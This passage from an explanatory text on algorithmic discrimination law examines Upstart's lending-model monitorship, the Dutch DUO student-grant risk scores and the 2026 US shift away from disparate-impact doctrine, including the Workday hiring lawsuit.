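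European law calls the same problem indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts people of one ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless the organisation can justify it:

1. The rule must have a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud.
2. It must be suitable, which means that it actually helps to achieve the aim.
3. It must be necessary, which means that no less harmful method would do.

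The main difference is who bears the burden of proof about alternatives. An American plaintiff must find a better model, which is very hard without the company's data, while a European organisation must show that its own method is necessary, so missing evidence counts against the organisation.

### A gap in loan approvals

Upstart's model predicts whether borrowers will default or repay early, using unusual data that includes where they went to college. Partner banks and investors fund the loans. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, concluded that graduates of colleges with mostly Black or Hispanic students paid more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but in December it agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax monitor its model. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance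 regulator, also required Upstart to test for adverse impact and research less discriminatory models.

Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' income. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial minority had the same average as the others.

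The monitor found no single input that worked mainly as a stand-in for race. But Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants', the monitor's cut-off for a gap worth pursuing (stricter than the four-fifths rule). The exact figure was withheld from the public reports. Relman Colfax chose not to adjust for creditworthiness, because even a legitimate factor may have a less harmful substitute. The result therefore established a disparity, but not that it was unjustified. Upstart called such gaps "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities, including credit scores", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the third question, whether another model could perform as well with a smaller gap.

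### The search for another model

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) describes how the monitor searched for a less discriminatory model. A program trained models on many combinations of Upstart's existing variables, using different training settings. The monitor then measured each model's accuracy and its gaps between groups. It ruled out any model that created a serious new gap for another group, significantly worsened an existing one, or predicted risk noticeably less accurately for some groups.

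Most candidates either lost too much accuracy or did not reduce the gap. Two were of interest:

| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points higher | 15.3 points higher |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Improved | Improved to at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Investors' expected profit | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

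The "points" come from a confidential measure that combines errors in predicting default and early repayment. The profit figures assume that Upstart's own model predicts every borrower correctly, which makes any other model look worse, but the monitor's tests suggested that all three models overestimated defaults. Model 2 predicted default as well as Upstart's model did, so its extra error was presumably in predicting early repayment.

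The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2 but not Model 4. But Upstart had replaced the model under review by the time the monitor finished, so the monitor recommended a method for choosing future models. The two sides could not agree on that method.

### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

The monitor reasoned that nobody knows a model's accuracy exactly. Upstart measured its model's error by splitting its loan records into five parts, training on four and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until it had tested on every part. The average error had a standard error of 10 points. The monitor proposed that an alternative model up to 10 points worse should count as good enough, since Upstart had been willing to use a model whose performance was that uncertain.

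Upstart instead compared the two models directly on the same parts of the data. Suppose they make these errors:

| Part of the data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 500 | 520 | 490 | 510 | 480 | 500 |
| Alternative | 505 | 524 | 496 | 514 | 486 | 505 |
| Difference | 5 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 5 |

The existing model's average has a standard error of about 7, so the monitor would accept the alternative at 505. But Upstart would reject it, because it is worse on every part and the average difference of 5 has a standard error of only 0.4.

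Upstart has the better statistical argument. The existing model's results vary mostly because some parts of the data are harder to predict, which affects both models. The monitor's margin also depends on how much data the lender has. It shrank from 10 points to about 5 when the monitor calculated it from 15 test results instead of five. With enough data, almost no alternative would qualify, even if the loss of accuracy were trivial.

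The monitor's better argument is that a real difference can be too small to matter. It trained simplified versions of an existing and an alternative model on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, where it did better on two of five parts. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because the monitor had used later data to decide which variables to drop from the alternative.

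A more practical standard is the loss of accuracy a lender already tolerates. Some lenders don't rebuild a model until its accuracy has fallen by 5%, and the monitor points out that such a lender can't easily call a smaller loss unacceptable when it would help Black applicants. Upstart replied that it differs from a bank because it depends on outside investors, who care a great deal about accuracy. Model 2 would have raised Upstart's fee income but cut its investors' expected profit by 3.6%. Statistics can't determine whether that cut is acceptable, and neither regulators nor courts had set a limit. The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

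Upstart adopted nearly all the other recommendations, including the 0.90 cut-off for starting a search. It also developed its own search method, based on adversarial debiasing, but planned to use it mainly when the ratio fell below 0.80. The monitor did not verify the company's claim that this method could greatly reduce disparities. In its final report, the monitor warned that a lender that demands equal accuracy will rarely if ever adopt an alternative, so even elaborate testing could become "window-dressing".

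### How often a good alternative exists

It makes sense to search for alternative models because many different models can predict almost equally well. In the experiments on US census records described earlier, the choice between similarly accurate models changed the prediction for 17% of people. Some of these models may also have smaller gaps between groups, so a lender that has trained only one model has little basis for saying that its gap is unavoidable.

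But there is less room for this as models improve. Suppose 800 of 1,000 white applicants and 600 of 1,000 Black applicants would repay a loan. A perfect model approves exactly those people, so the ratio of the Black approval rate to the white one is 0.75. A model that makes 100 mistakes in each group could, in theory, approve 700 people in both, by wrongly approving 100 Black applicants and wrongly refusing 100 white ones. With only 10 mistakes in each group, the highest possible ratio is 610/790, or 0.77. Developers can't control a real model's mistakes this precisely, so the actual room is smaller still. A higher ratio also doesn't always help applicants, since a borrower who defaults is worse off for having been approved.

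A search can also find models that look fairer only by chance, as may have happened at pymetrics. The monitor reduced this risk by using 100,000 applicants and testing whether the improvements were statistically significant. A lender could also test the chosen model on applicants whose data was not used in the search. This test would still have the problem of selective labels, because Upstart's records showed repayment only for people who had received loans.

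### Three criteria for suspecting a student

Dutch students who live away from their parents can get a larger grant, and DUO checks whether they really live where they say. It gave each recipient a risk score from 0 to 180 based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those registered close to their parents scored higher. Officials then went through the list and chose whom to investigate, usually with a home visit.

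According to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that DUO hired to investigate, journalists reported in June 2023 that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had helped in disputes with DUO had a migration background. But students who hire a lawyer may differ from the rest. DUO had no data on recipients' origins, so it sent its records to the national statistics office, CBS, which knew where the students and their parents were born. CBS returned only totals for groups of more than ten people, so DUO and its auditor could measure the disparity without learning any student's origin.

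Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives these results for 2014:

| Stage | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| All recipients | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected for a check | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visit found nothing wrong | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visit found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were twice as likely as those of Dutch origin to be rated high risk and 6.2 times as likely to be selected. They were three times as likely to receive a visit that found nothing wrong. DUO selected about 3.2% of them and 0.5% of students of Dutch origin.

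Two of the criteria, type of education and distance from parents, acted as proxies for a non-European background. Students with that background made up 63% of those in the lowest levels of vocational education, compared with 13% at universities. They made up over 40% of students living within a kilometre of their parents, but 11% of those living more than 50 kilometres away. Age slightly offset this effect, because students with a non-European background tended to be older.

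Most of the gap arose after the algorithm had assigned its risk ratings. Even among students rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, though it did not investigate the cause. The officials' instructions may have contributed, since they excluded student houses from visits and treated registration with relatives as a reason for one. An auditor who compared only the shares rated high risk in 2019 would have missed the problem, because students with a non-European background were slightly less likely to get that rating. This was partly because DUO often didn't know their parents' address and put them in a separate "unknown" category. Outside that category, the algorithm still tended to give them higher risk ratings than students of Dutch origin. Overall, students with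 a non-European background were 3.6 times as likely to be selected.

### Why the state accepted that it had discriminated

DUO could have defended itself with the 2014 figures, which imply that it found misuse on about 60% of visits to students with a non-European background, compared with about 17% of visits to everyone else. Algorithm Audit attributes the large number of cases in the first group mostly to excessive checking. Excessive checking can explain why DUO found so many cases, but not why it found misuse on a larger share of its visits to that group.

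However, the 60% covers only the students whom officials picked, so it doesn't show that this group misused grants more often. Officials may have had better evidence against some groups than others. The visits may also have been biased, which Algorithm Audit could not test. DUO upheld students' objections equally often whatever the students' origin, which is a reassuring sign.

Enough random checks would have shown how common misuse was in each group, but the ones DUO carried out in 2014 and 2017 were too few. If the true rates were 2% and 4%, DUO would have needed about 1,140 random visits in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 2,280 visits, is smaller than the number of students DUO selected for checks in 2014.

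On 1 March 2024, before the government had seen any of the CBS figures, the education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, concluded that DUO had indirectly discriminated, and he apologised (Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap, *Studiefinanciering*, 2024). He based this conclusion on *Onderzoek Misbruik Uitwonendenbeurs*, in which the consulting firm PwC reviewed the checks using migration statistics by postcode. PwC could not establish with certainty that DUO had treated equal cases equally between 2012 and 2023. Dijkgraaf later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the government had not set up the checks carefully enough.

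This fits the European test. Preventing misuse of grants is a legitimate aim, but because the rule weighed so heavily on one group, the government also had to show that its method was suitable and necessary. It was not enough that a student registered 500 metres from their parents' home is plausibly more likely to be cheating. Loof (2024), in *‘Toeslagenschandaal’ en ‘DUO-debacle’*, discusses this test in connection with DUO and the earlier childcare benefits scandal.

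Some politicians thought the apology was too mild. In the Tweede Kamer, the MP Doğukan Ergin asked what was "indirect" about the discrimination when officials had discussed selecting students by origin in 2010. The distinction matters because European law allows almost no justification for direct ethnic discrimination. The minister maintained that PwC had found no direct role for data on origin in the selection (Soepboer and Dijkgraaf, 2024, *Vragen van het lid Soepboer*).

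### Should unequal results need a justification at all?

The Dutch government accepted that it had to justify the gap, but the US federal government now disputes that such gaps must be justified. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. Nearly every hiring requirement affects some groups more than others, so an employer who fears a lawsuit has a reason to monitor results by race and adjust them.

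Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, outscored other candidates on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination, since the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The city had treated firefighters who earned a promotion worse because of their race, and critics see this as the natural result of disparate-impact doctrine.

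Defenders reply that the test doesn't require equal results. An employer with a large disparity still wins if its requirement is necessary for the job and nobody can show a better one. They also argue that a law limited to intentional discrimination would leave many needless barriers in place. Duke Power's diploma rule would have survived, because the lower courts had found no bad intent. The argument is stronger for software, because a model has no intentions and its developers may not know about the gap. The health-care score that predicted cost instead of illness is an example.

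The critics seem right about the incentive, since Pymetrics chose its models partly by their results for each race. But its models gave the same score to any two applicants with the same game results, which is very different from cancelling a promotion that someone has already earned. Upstart's Model 2 would also have applied one rule to everyone. The critics answer that a neutral rule is still discriminatory if a company chose it to change the racial balance, which would make even the search for a less discriminatory model suspect.

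Under the memo, a plaintiff can still win by showing that an equally effective alternative exists, so an employer has good reason to look for one first. But an employer who then switches models because of what it finds risks being accused of acting on race.

### US policy in late 2026

In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) then stopped using disparate-impact theory in civil rights cases.

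The Office of Legal Counsel's memo followed on 9 June 2026. It declares the EEOC's guidelines unconstitutional and reads the employment law, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, much more narrowly:

- An employer need only show that a requirement is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Tests and background checks count as job-related unless they are plainly arbitrary.
- The person suing must show that the specific requirement caused the disparity, not some outside factor or another of the employer's practices.
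- The person suing must also give specific evidence of an alternative that is equally effective and has a smaller disparity.

The memo covers employment, not lending, but its third point resembles Upstart's position. A model that is measurably less accurate, even by a trivial amount, would probably not count as equally effective.

Lawyers disagree about which agencies the memo binds. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* describes it as binding only on the EEOC, while the National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) describes it as binding on all federal agencies. The memo is not a court ruling and doesn't change the statute. Workers can still sue under federal and state law, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out.

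On 30 June, the EEOC withdrew two documents that were nearly 40 years old, and former agency leaders called the memo a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that stops testing its software because the issue is no longer a federal priority could still lose a private suit or a suit under a state law such as Illinois's.

### The case against Workday

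Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, brought the largest such suit in 2023, against the software company Workday. He says employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. On 22 June 2026, 13 days after the memo, federal judge Rita Lin let most of the disputed claims proceed, as Sellers reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026).

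Lin ruled that California's anti-discrimination law can apply when Workday screens out-of-state applicants for out-of-state jobs, because the company allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. If the ruling stands, one state's law could cover applicants across the country, whatever federal agencies decide. She also allowed a claim that the software treats gaps in employment history as a sign of disability to proceed. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and people over 40 remain.

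Workday denies wrongdoing and says its technology looks only at qualifications. The ruling lets the claims go ahead without deciding whether that is true. Workday's tools rejected about 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue, according to court filings, so there are plenty of data. But a single pass rate for each group across all employers would prove little either way, as the pymetrics records showed. The plaintiffs will probably need results for particular jobs and, if Workday can justify its criteria, evidence that a less discriminatory version would have worked as well. The case was still open in August, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026).
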